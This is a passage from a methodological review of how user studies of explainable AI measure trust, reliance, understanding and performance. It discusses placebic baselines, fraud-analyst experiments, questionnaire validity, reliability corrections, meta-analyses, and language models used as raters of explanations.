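But this held only for a trust score that combined several questions. On a single question about trust in the recommendations, the real explanations made no significant difference. The combined score included how transparent the website seemed, which an explanation could raise without making anyone more willing to rely on the recommendations. The teenagers also rated the website as more competent, so transparency does not explain the whole effect.

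A bad explanation can even make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible-sounding explanations that did not reflect the model than when it gave none.

The baseline also matters for tests of learning. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics with up to ten practice puzzles. When a player made a mistake, an AI assistant recommended the right move. One group received only the recommendation, a second also received placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third also received actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then attempted up to five test puzzles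 without help. The score for a puzzle was 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds), so a player who needed two moves and 50 seconds scored 0.1.

| Average score | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In the test, players given actionable explanations did significantly better than those given placebic ones (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than those given none. The later pension experiment had the same pattern for errors. In both experiments, the placebic group had the worst average in the test, although it was not significantly worse than the group without explanations. Compared with a no-explanation baseline, a placebic baseline can therefore make a real explanation look less impressive when the measure is trust and more impressive when the measure is learning.

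The chess results also depend on which attempts count. Shymanski and colleagues left out unfinished puzzles, very slow attempts and those with more than ten mistakes, reducing the number of test attempts from 371 to 208. These exclusions removed people who were guessing, but may also have removed some who had learned nothing from the explanations.

Neither experiment supports the proposal in their paper that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none. Satisfaction with the chess assistant did not differ significantly among the three groups. In the pension experiment, Shymanski and colleagues report that people with placebic explanations were no more satisfied with the practice section than people with none (p = 0.61). The design of the chess experiment may have hidden an effect, because the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, which could have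 annoyed the players who received one.

The choice of comparison group can change a study's conclusion even when no group receives a placebic explanation. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visual explanations, rules and written text for Bayesian optimization, a method for deciding which settings to try next. Each format raised the overall trust score compared with no explanation. A researcher who had compared only the formats could have concluded that explanations have no effect on trust. Because the study had no placebic group, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the explanations' content.

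Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, varied the baseline in small steps, using language models instead of people. The models judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use was and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.33 when they saw only the forecast and its inputs, 3.81 when they also saw SHAP scores and error statistics, and 3.92 when they saw a written explanation as well. Confidence was much higher with the explanation than with only the forecast and its inputs, but the text itself added just 0.11, which was not significant, and did not improve accuracy. People may react differently, but an experiment with people could also overstate the effect of an explanation if the explained version contained more data.

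### The choice of cases

In the invented example about reliance, explanations raised accuracy with one AI and lowered it with a less accurate one. The AI's accuracy can also decide which of two explanations wins. If a is the share of cases on which the AI is right, the results of the food experiment give an overall accuracy of:

- Similar plates: 0.78a + 0.63(1 − a)
- List of ingredients: 0.81a + 0.48(1 − a)

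With the AI's actual accuracy of 75%, this gives 74% for the similar plates and 73% for the list. If the AI were right half the time, the similar plates would give 71% and the list 65%. If it were right 95% of the time, the similar plates would give 77% and the list 79%. The list moves ahead when the AI's accuracy passes about 83%. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same with a better or worse AI, and the difference between 78% and 81% may be due to chance. Researchers could check the assumption by varying the AI's accuracy, but only 13.2% of the studies in *How explainable AI affects human performance* did so.

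The timing of the AI's mistakes may also matter. Buçinca and colleagues put the mistakes at positions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for every participant, so two of the six came just before the final questionnaire. Half of the participants saw each kind of explanation last, which keeps the comparison between the two fair. But the same AI might have received higher trust ratings if its last mistakes had come earlier.

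The mix of cases also matters when experts do their normal work. Amarasinghe and colleagues returned to an online shop where Jesus and colleagues had tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts. A model gives each purchase a risk score, and the analysts review the doubtful ones. In the earlier experiment, the score alone made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. That experiment used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases, although only about 15% of the purchases analysts normally review are fraudulent.

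Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same three analysts on purchases they had not seen before, with the real proportion of fraud. The analysts could also pass difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers measured success by estimating how much revenue the shop would lose from wrong decisions. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but they estimated that blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80, because the customer may give up or not return, while letting a fraudulent one through costs $300.

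| | Score alone | Score and SHAP | Score and LIME | Score and random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Fraudulent purchases caught | 49.3% | 38.4% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Legitimate purchases blocked | 12.0% | 10.6% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Revenue lost | 8.9% | 9.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Seconds per decision | 51 | 67 | 58 | 56 |

This time the score alone improved accuracy, from 76.6% without any AI, and the explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions. SHAP made the analysts significantly slower. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the greatest loss of revenue. These differences are too small to rank the methods. The two measures disagree because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate purchases with LIME, which helps accuracy when most purchases are legitimate, but also caught less fraud. An analyst who approved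 everything would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any of these conditions.

Restoring the equal mix would also change the order. If the analysts caught and blocked the same shares of purchases as in the table, their accuracy in a half-fraudulent sample would be about 69% with the score alone and 65% with LIME. This does not prove that the mix of cases caused the two experiments' results to differ, because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once. For example, Jesus and colleagues had asked the analysts questions after their decisions only when they saw explanations, and the questions themselves may have made the analysts more careful.

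The analysts' own ratings differed from the other measures. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They noticed when the explanations listed random features. Their confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone, and they rated the quality of the information much lower. But they did not pass more cases to a senior colleague, and their decisions were about as good as with real explanations. The experiment had only three analysts, and they saw the random features near the end, when they may already have learned to ignore the explanations.

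## What this does to comparisons between studies

Researchers can see when measures conflict within one experiment because they have all the results. Someone comparing two experiments has less information and often starts from the names of the measures, which are a poor guide.

### One name for several measures

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* surveyed 97 papers with user studies of explanations. Some measured trust with questionnaires. Others recorded how often people agreed with the AI, which the survey calls observed trust and this report calls reliance. Nine papers used their own trust questionnaires, and five of those asked people to rate a single statement. If one paper found that explanations raised trust and another found that they did not, both could be right, because they may have measured different things.

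"Reliance" can cause the opposite confusion. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it as whether the user is willing to give the machine control of the task, and a user could be willing without ever doing so.

The survey also lists 38 papers that measured how well people understood a model. Thirteen used only self-ratings, 16 used only tests, and nine used both. The survey concludes that explanations improve people's ratings of their own understanding but have mixed effects on their test results. A paper's finding that explanations "improve understanding" may therefore depend on which measure the researchers chose, and readers can check this only in the nine papers that used both.

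Researchers who name the same questionnaire may still have asked different questions. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024), a review of 73 papers, describes several studies that measured trust with scales McKnight and colleagues published in 2002 for online shops. One experiment kept one of the three original statements about benevolence and one of the four about competence. Another kept two about benevolence and three about competence, and changed some of the wording. For example, "would do its best to help me" became "wants to understand my needs and preferences", although an AI could do either without the other.

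Reviewers can also confuse different forms of a scale. The review states that none of the four studies that used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale kept its original form, which it describes as nine statements rated for importance on a three-point scale. That appears to be the form Hoffman and colleagues gave to the judges who vetted their draft. Their form for users has eight statements and a five-point scale. Two of the four studies also used eight statements and a five-point scale, so they may have followed the 2018 instructions correctly. Another used five statements and a seven-point scale, and the last gave no details.

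### One questionnaire under another name

In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), 15 people played a loan approval game. They received no explanation, feature scores, a more detailed explanation or an interactive one, and then rated their trust in the AI and its "explainability".

Sunny describes the explainability scale as covering correctness, completeness, coherence and contextual utility, and credits it to a framework by Nauta and colleagues that lists twelve properties of good explanations. But the seven statements in the appendix match the 2023 version of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, from knowing how the tool works to seeing how accurate it is. The reference list includes a paper by Hoffman and colleagues about trust, but neither of the papers that published this scale.

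The wrong label could mislead a reader about the results. In Nauta's framework, correctness means that the explanation describes the model faithfully, and none of the seven statements measures that. The closest is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is. Interactive explanations averaged 4.15 for explainability and feature scores averaged 3.42, so a reader who relied on the label might conclude that the interactive ones were more faithful. A reviewer searching for papers that cite the Explanation Satisfaction Scale would miss this study, and one collecting evidence on Nauta's properties would wrongly include it.

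The group without explanations also has an explainability score, 2.81. Every statement refers to "the explanation" or "this explanation", so it is unclear what these people were rating.

Sunny calls the results exploratory, and the sample is too small to support more than that. The paper states 15 people were enough to detect medium-sized effects, but a comparison of four separate groups would need well over a hundred people. It also describes the explainability scale as five-point in one place and seven-point in another.

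### How varied the practice is

Such differences are normal in this field. In the review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, only 19 of the 73 papers used an evaluation framework, such as a published questionnaire, that another paper in the sample also used. Together, the papers measured 30 properties, some of which overlap. Trust in the AI was measured most often, in 46 of 77 studies, partly because the reviewers searched for papers with words like "trust" in their abstracts.

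Other reviews agree. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz et al., 2025) examines 65 user studies and finds a lack of validation, standardization and documentation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An et al., 2025) sorts the measures in 100 articles into six dimensions and notes that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 experiments and consider research on how explanations affect people's perceptions and results to be conceptually fragmented. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) calls the state of research "rather chaotic and unstructured". This is consistent with Vereschak and colleagues' count of 21 trust questionnaires in 32 papers.

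The reviews probably share some papers, so their counts don't add up to several hundred separate studies. An experiment with its own questionnaire can still be a good experiment, but its result is hard to compare with results from experiments that used different questionnaires.

### Contradictory findings

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) describes many inconsistent results, both within and between studies. Explanations sometimes help less than researchers expected, sometimes make no difference and sometimes do harm. Even models simple enough to show in full can mislead people. In one case, people who saw a decision tree wrongly assumed that the feature at the top was the most important.

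Sokol and Vogt suggest several causes. Researchers often neglect the context, use slightly different procedures or replace real tasks with simplified ones. They also test an XAI system as a single block, although a bad result could come from any of its parts: the method that computes the explanation, the display, or the way it communicates with the user. Finally, researchers rarely consider the quality of the model itself. If a bank's model has learned a meaningless pattern, a faithful explanation will look absurd, and users may give it a low rating.

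All of these causes are plausible, but Sokol and Vogt reviewed existing work and did not vary the causes one at a time, so they cannot say how much each contributes. Some of the contradictions may also disappear once a reader checks what each study measured.

They propose testing the parts of an XAI system separately, much as software engineers test components before testing the whole program. Computed checks would establish whether the explanation is correct, and user studies would test how well the display works. A new method of producing counterfactuals would then need only the computed checks, because in their view researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people.

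The evidence on whether counterfactual explanations increase trust looks unsettled. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites two experiments in which they did and two in which they did not. In its own experiment, which measured reliance, counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, while the increase for those that gave a single value was not significant. The ranges had this effect only when participants could see all the information about a case. When the researchers hid important features, every group followed the AI most of the time. A computed check of correctness would not have predicted the difference between ranges and single values or the effect of hiding features.

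### How unreliable measures shrink effects

Two experiments can also seem to contradict each other because one used a less reliable measure. Researchers often report the effect of an explanation as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Random errors in the answers largely cancel out in a group's average, but they spread the individual scores further apart. This increases the standard deviation and so makes d smaller. If reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people, then:

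observed d ≈ true d × √reliability

Suppose an explanation raises felt understanding by half a standard deviation, a true d of 0.50:

| Reliability | Observed d | People needed per group | Chance of a significant result with 64 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 64 | 80% |
| 0.86 | 0.46 | 74 | 74% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 127 | 51% |

(The third column is the number of people needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level. The value of 0.86 is the alpha that Hoffman and colleagues reported for the Explanation Satisfaction Scale.)

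Two teams could test this explanation with 64 people per group, one using a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.86 and the other a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.50. About half the time, exactly one team would get a significant result. Readers would then see conflicting findings, although the explanation worked equally well in both experiments.

Tests of performance have the same problem. Suppose people make correct decisions 70% of the time on average, their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and an explanation adds 3 points to everyone's accuracy. If each person makes 10 decisions, luck accounts for most of the differences between people's scores, and the observed d is about 0.20. The same 3-point benefit gives a d of about 0.44 if each person makes 100 decisions.

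Researchers can correct for unreliability by dividing the observed d by the square root of the reliability. This brings both 0.46 and 0.35 back to 0.50, if the errors are random and the questionnaires measure the same construct.

If the constructs differ, the correction doesn't help. Suppose one team measures felt understanding, which the explanation raises by 0.50, and the other measures tested understanding, which it raises by 0.10. If both measures have a reliability of 0.86, the teams will observe effects of 0.46 and 0.09, and the correction will return 0.50 and 0.10. The gap remains because the explanation affects the two constructs differently. Averaging the corrected values gives 0.30, which is wrong for both constructs.

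The correction also can't change the direction of an effect, since the square root of the reliability is always positive. In the real task of the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted the list of ingredients more but caught more of the AI's mistakes when shown the similar plates. Correcting for reliability couldn't reconcile these two results, whatever estimate was used.

A small correction does not show that the questions measure separate qualities. In the fake-review experiment by Naveed and colleagues, the satisfaction and understandability questions would need little correction, but they hardly distinguished the two qualities.

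### Averages over many studies

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. It has to express them in a common unit, such as Cohen's d or a correlation. A common unit makes it possible to compare a five-point scale with a seven-point scale, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing a question about confidence with one about benevolence.

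Meta-analyses also report how much the results differ. A common measure is I², the share of the variation between results that chance in sampling does not explain:

I² = (Q − df) / Q

Q is the sum of the squared distances between each result and the average, weighted by precision, and df is the number of results minus one. If the results differed only by chance, Q would roughly equal df and I² would be near zero.

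In Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis of 90 studies, the average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2. They call this moderate, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also differed a great deal between studies (I² = 78%). Atf and Lewis don't explain how they combined different measures of trust or whether they corrected for unreliability. They write that they excluded qualitative studies, yet count 30 studies that used interviews or observation. The average is some evidence that explanations and trust tend to go together, but it is not a good estimate of how much an explanation would change any particular kind of trust.

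Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, dealt with unlike measures by leaving most of them out. The meta-analysis includes only experiments that scored people's decisions as correct or incorrect. Haag dropped 37 articles because they had no suitable measure of this kind, another 82 because they had no control group, and 15 because participants had to predict the model's output instead of doing a task with its help. Of the articles that passed all the checks, 27 remained, with 33 studies:

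| Comparison | Participants | Average effect (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations and no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| AI with explanations and AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

For AI with explanations and AI alone, Q was 133.48 and df was 67, so I² is (133.48 − 67) / 133.48, or 50%.

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI and very little from its explanations. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 equals about one percentage point.

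Even the overall average benefit of explanations may be too high. The average was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

The results still varied when only one kind of measure was used. When Haag removed the five most extreme results, I² fell to 15% and the average hardly changed, at 0.10, so a few experimental conditions produced most of the variation. But removing extreme results tends to make the rest look more alike, and it doesn't explain what was different about those five. Part of the variation may come from the control groups, because some saw only the AI's prediction while others also saw how confident it was. Accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right and which cases people see.

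I² is 78% for trust and 50% for performance, but the trust questionnaires may not be the cause of the difference. I² is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between studies, not the size of those differences. Larger studies have less sampling error, so the same real differences produce a higher I². The two meta-analyses also cover different experiments.

The same caution applies to comparisons between types of explanation. Compared with AI alone, the average effect was 0.11 for feature scores, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for feature scores was significant, but the three did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49). Even a significant difference might have arisen because the studies of feature scores used easier tasks or better models than those of counterfactuals.

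### Comparisons that hold up

Comparing conditions within one study avoids many of these problems. If a trust questionnaire overstates everyone's trust by half a point, the differences between conditions stay the same. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), the same people answered the same questions about their trust in an AI code reviewer under three conditions. They trusted it significantly more with full explanations than with none. A reader can accept that result for this questionnaire without knowing whether a score of 4 means the same in code review as in medicine.

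The size of the effect is harder to compare with other studies. The paper reports a partial eta squared of 0.2, so the conditions accounted for a fifth of the variation left after removing stable differences between people. An experiment that gives each condition to different people cannot remove those differences, so the same explanation could appear to have a smaller effect. Of the 97 papers in the survey, about 30% used the same people for every condition and just over 55% used different people. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because what they learned under one condition could affect the next.

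A bias cancels out only if it affects all conditions equally. That is doubtful when one group rates explanations and another, like Sunny's group without explanations, has none to rate.

A study's design also limits the comparisons that can be made within it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model help people with seven kinds of XAI chart. The explanations raised felt understanding for all seven, with estimated gains from 0.19 to 0.53, and the gains did not differ significantly between charts (p = 0.431). This is good evidence that the explanations made people feel they understood such charts better, but the gains should not be used to rank the XAI methods, because each method appeared in only one scenario and some scenarios may have been easier to explain.

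Comparisons between studies are more trustworthy when researchers repeat the same task with the same measure, as Buçinca and colleagues did with their food experiments. Researchers can also keep the comparison the same and change the setting. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defective electronic products and radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Both experiments randomly assigned people to receive the AI's score either alone or with a heatmap, so both measured what the heatmap added. If it had helped only the radiologists, the setting would be a likely reason, although the design could not separate the effects of expertise, task and model.

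*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* gives a hypothetical example in which two experiments test SHAP explanations and only one finds that they increase trust. If both experiments used the same questions and procedure, researchers could look for the cause in the users or in the decisions they were making, though they would still need to check for measurement invariance if the users were very different. If the questions also differed, researchers couldn't tell whether the explanations had worked differently or the experiments had measured different things.

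Real differences of this kind exist. The review describes interviews about two AI systems in finance, one for approving credit and one for detecting fraud. Both systems gave feature scores to experts without a technical background. The fraud experts found separate scores inadequate because they needed to see how the factors fitted into a plausible story, while the credit experts did not mention this need. An experiment could test the difference by asking both groups the same questions about separate scores and about an account that connects them.

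## Shared criteria, validated scales and language-model judges

Researchers must agree on what to ask before they can ask two groups the same questions. Several teams have tried to standardize the vocabulary, the questionnaires or the experiments. A more recent proposal is to replace human raters with a language model.

### Common lists of properties

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected 606 papers from twelve computer science conferences held between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced an XAI method. About a third of those evaluated their method only by showing examples that looked convincing, and about a fifth tested it with users. Nauta and colleagues argue that explainability isn't something a method either has or lacks. They divide it into twelve properties, known as Co-12 because of their first two letters:

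| Property | A question it raises in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Did the low balance really drive the denial? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does the explanation cover? |
| Consistency | Does the bank get the same explanation if it runs the method again? |
| Continuity | Would an applicant with $4,010 get almost the same explanation? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why the model chose denial and not approval? |
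| Covariate complexity | Does it use simple features, such as her balance, or complicated combinations? |
| Compactness | How long is it? |
| Composition | Is the format clear? |
| Confidence | Does it say how certain the model is? |
| Context | Does it suit her needs and knowledge? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know about lending? |
| Controllability | Can she ask for more detail? |

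The list helps readers notice what a study has left out. It also separates correctness from coherence, which are easy to confuse. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a heatmap that shows why a model recognized a bird. If the heatmap looks wrong, the model may be relying on the wrong part of the image, or the XAI method may be misreporting which part it relies on. A single overall quality rating would not distinguish between these problems.

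Researchers who agree on a property still have to choose a test for it. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of models that classify time series, tests coherence by checking whether different XAI methods agree. Another team could ask the bank's analysts whether the explanation makes sense. If the methods agreed on an explanation that the analysts found absurd, the two teams would report opposite results for "coherence".

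Tests of one property can also conflict within a single study. *EXCODER* measures output-completeness, a form of completeness, with a preservation check and a deletion check. The first tests whether the highlighted features alone preserve the model's output, and the second tests whether removing them changes it. The two checks can disagree, just as sufficiency and comprehensiveness did on the film review. Classifying both as measures of completeness doesn't help anyone decide whether the explanation is good.

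Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics requiring no human participants. They sorted more than 360 metrics into 41 groups, putting together metrics that work in similar ways, and classified the groups by type of explanation and by seven criteria: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. A researcher who has developed a new kind of counterfactual can use this classification to find metrics that apply to it, and to avoid reporting three versions of the same calculation as independent evidence. But the classification doesn't include a rule for choosing between metrics that give conflicting results.

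Researchers haven't settled on a vocabulary either. Nauta and colleagues use "correctness" for what Dembinsky and colleagues call "fidelity". Their review compares 30 earlier ones, many of which have their own lists of criteria. The philosopher Timo Speith has counted nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications.

Long lists are also hard to use in full. Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein, in *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, tried to apply the 2023 framework by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, which has about 30 properties. Many available metrics worked only for classification models or feature scores. The framework also lacked some properties that matter for recommendations, so they added four. One was coverage, because some recommenders can explain a film only if enough similar users have watched it. They concluded that testing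 every suitable format with users wasn't feasible. Researchers therefore have to select a few properties, and two teams working from the same list may select different ones.

Nauta and colleagues see the most promise in training models to do well on such metrics. The choice of metric would then matter more, because a model can score well without having the quality the metric is meant to measure, as with the detector that raised comprehensiveness scores without changing the model's performance.

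### Better questionnaires

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) introduced the System Causability Scale, a set of ten statements about explanations, including one on whether they help the user understand causality. Its format comes from the System Usability Scale, which designers have used since the 1980s to rate software. The System Causability Scale had hardly been tested when it was published.

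For example, one doctor in Ottawa rated a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from seven inputs, such as age and cholesterol. The ten ratings, each from 1 to 5, added up to 43 out of 50, for a score of 0.86. Someone who strongly disagrees with every statement scores 0.20 and someone who is neutral throughout scores 0.60, so 0.86 should not be read as 86%.

Half the statements in the older usability scale are unfavourable, for example that the system was unnecessarily complex, so a person who agrees with everything gets a middling score. The same person gets full marks on the causability scale, because agreeing with any of its statements raises the score. The causability scale also contains the statement about understanding explanations "within the context of my work", which patients and clinicians may read differently.

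Holzinger and colleagues announced an evaluation study but didn't include one. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) report in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* that the scale had so far been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

Wijekoon and colleagues did much more work on their own scale, XEQ. It measures a whole interaction, in which a user may ask several questions and get several explanations. They took 33 statements from existing questionnaires, including the causability scale and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and added seven about interaction. Removing duplicates and merging similar statements left 32. Thirteen XAI experts then rated each statement's relevance, and the researchers kept the 18 that at least ten experts considered relevant.

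This was slightly more lenient than usual, because four of the 18 statements had the support of 77% of the experts, just under the customary 78%. Researchers usually want a scale as a whole to have either average support of at least 90% or unanimous support for at least 80% of its statements. XEQ had average support of 88% and unanimous support for 22% of its statements. Wijekoon and colleagues went ahead because meeting one of the two criteria is enough, although strictly the scale met neither.

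They then tested it on 238 people. Some imagined being a student getting course advice from a chatbot, and others imagined applying for welfare. Each person saw a recorded interaction that was either good or deliberately poor. The good interactions averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor ones 58.

The paper reports this difference as a Cohen's d of 1.76, which doesn't fit its other results. With 238 people, the p-value of its t-test implies a d of about 0.8. A classifier that guessed from the answers which version a person had seen was right 63% of the time. Guesses based on a single score should be right about 66% of the time if d is 0.8 and about 81% if it is 1.76. An effect of 0.8 is still large, and the scale clearly detects some difference between the versions.

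It is hard to tell what the XEQ score measures. The poor interactions had less variety, did not match the user's aims or knowledge, and did little to encourage engagement, so any of these could have lowered the ratings. Like Hoffman and colleagues, Wijekoon and colleagues call the result discriminant validity, although they gave participants no other questionnaire and no test of understanding. Someone with a high XEQ score may have learned a lot from the chatbot or just enjoyed a smooth conversation.

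The evidence for reliability is better. Cronbach's alpha was 0.956, though with 18 statements, an average correlation of about 0.55 between them is enough to produce an alpha that high. More usefully, 35 people filled in the scale again after four weeks, and their two scores correlated at 0.76. The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.86. The Spearman–Brown formula gives this value for the average of both sittings (2 × 0.756 / 1.756), so a researcher who uses the scale once should expect a reliability closer to 0.76.

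Wijekoon and colleagues divide the statements into four dimensions: learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. However, their analysis found a single dominant factor. Each statement was closely tied to its assigned dimension, but that would also happen if all 18 statements measured one general impression, as in the fake-review experiment. Another problem is that "learning" includes a statement about whether the interaction helped build trust in the AI, so a persuasive chatbot could raise its learning score without teaching people anything.

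Wijekoon and colleagues plan to collect XEQ scores for more than 100 real systems and call the top 10% "excellent". This ranking would be valid only if students, welfare applicants and doctors all use the scale in the same way. They could begin to check this with their existing data, since students and welfare applicants rated the same 18 statements.

### Experiments for others to reuse

Even a good questionnaire can give misleading results in a badly designed experiment. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, report on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where 20 researchers drafted experiments that others could reuse. They began by recording, for each criterion, where the evidence comes from and whether it is subjective:

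| Criterion | Source | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | People | Subjective |
| Actual understanding | People | Objective |
| Fidelity | Model | Objective |
| Stability (similar cases get similar explanations) | Model or people | Either |
| Performance of the person and AI together | People | Objective |
| Self-reported trust | People | Subjective |
| Reliance | People | Objective |

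This would prevent much of the confusion between studies. Researchers who used these entries couldn't report agreement with the AI as trust, and readers would know whether "understanding" meant a rating or a test result.

The seminar also matched criteria to purposes. For auditing an AI, it chose the auditor's actual understanding, fidelity, stability, coverage of enough cases, and the auditor's self-reported trust in the system. Trust is an odd criterion here, because an explanation that reveals a hiring model uses race should make the auditor trust the model less. The law students who saw the real rules of the bail model trusted it least, so the most informative explanation would have ranked last by this criterion.

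Small groups then sketched three experiments:

- **Improving a model.** Medical experts correct an AI that sorts images of tumours into five types, some with explanations and some without. The AI makes three mistakes in 20 images. The researchers measure how well the experts do and whether the model improves after retraining on their corrections.
- **Assessing fairness.** Job applicants, hiring managers, job centre staff and watchdogs look at different interfaces for a hiring AI and fill in a questionnaire on how well it does its job.
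- **Supporting a decision.** Nurses decide which of ten patients gets the only free intensive care bed. They choose first without help and then see the AI's ranking, either alone, with a counterfactual or with feature scores that compare two patients.

The intensive care design is the most complete. It includes a control group that sees the AI's advice without explanations, sets the AI's accuracy at 80%, and reports results separately for correct and wrong advice. That separation would have revealed the over-reliance in the invented example with 100 decisions. The design would still need a group with placebic explanations, and asking nurses to decide first may change how they use the advice.

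The tumour design also has a sensible control group, but each expert sees only three mistakes. With so few, the researchers would need many experts to measure over-reliance well, and medical experts are hard to recruit.

The hiring design would measure whether people think the AI is fair, but not whether they can judge its fairness correctly. To test that, the researchers would need to include a model they know to be unfair, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did for bail decisions.

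All three are plans without results, so the case for them rests on the known faults of earlier experiments. Teams that used the same design could compare their findings much more easily. But the seminar deliberately kept its definition of fidelity general, so two teams could follow the same plan with different fidelity measures and rank the explanations differently.

### Defining the problem first

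Haufe and colleagues think this leaves the most important step until too late. They want researchers to find out what a user needs to know, state it as a mathematical problem, and only then design an XAI method. Researchers would next analyze theoretically what the method can do and test it on data where the right answer is known. They would work on other qualities, such as robustness, last.

Their disagreement with the seminar is clearest in their suppressor example, where X1 = Y − X2 and the model adds X1 and X2 to recover the target Y. The seminar suggests testing fidelity by masking a feature and checking whether the output changes. An explanation that names X2 would pass this test, although X2 carries no information about Y.

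Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property, to rule out such explanations. A method has this property if it gives a feature a nonzero score only when that feature is statistically associated with the target. SHAP and LIME don't have it, but an approach called Pattern does in this example because it relates the model's output to one feature at a time. The output equals Y, which is independent of X2, so X2 gets a score of zero. X1 contains Y and gets a positive score.

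Once the question is this precise, the two verdicts on X2 no longer conflict, because they are answers to different questions. "Correctness" then depends on the question, whereas Nauta and colleagues use the term to mean faithfulness to the model.

The statistical association property is a precise requirement, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose half of all people carry one genetic mutation, half independently carry another, and a disease strikes those with exactly one of the two. Neither mutation alone is associated with the disease, but together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both mutations a score of zero, although people hope to use XAI to find such combinations, among other things. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for the purposes they discuss, and this example casts doubt on whether it is even necessary.

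They acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what users meant, and recommend that experts from several fields and the people who will use the explanations agree on the definition. Such agreement may be hard to reach. For American lending notices, even a statute and official commentary settled only part of the definition.

Some well-defined questions also can't be answered with the available data. For example, to recommend the smallest real change that would get an applicant approved, a method generally needs complete knowledge of how income, savings and the other inputs affect one another, which a bank rarely has. Formalizing the question lets researchers discover this before they build the method.

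Where a definition exists, researchers can build data with a known ground truth. For example, they have added artificial lesions to real brain scans and checked whether XAI methods highlight them. A method that misses the lesions has clearly failed, but one that finds them may still fail on real disease, which can look different.

### Language models as raters

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers may ask a language model to rate explanations instead. *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from five XAI methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. The model scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities while playing one of four roles: machine learning developer, data scientist, manager or end user. This produced 17,252 sets of ratings, far more than any of the user studies could collect.

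The main analysis uses the 9,988 sets in which the model read explanations as text, without charts. The table shows omega squared, an estimate of how much of the variation in ratings goes with the role or with the XAI method:

| Rated quality | Role | XAI method |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived simplicity | 0.711 | 0.189 |
| Interpretability | 0.630 | 0.135 |
| Clarity | 0.596 | 0.109 |
| Actionability | 0.467 | 0.323 |
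| Trust calibration | 0.304 | 0.519 |
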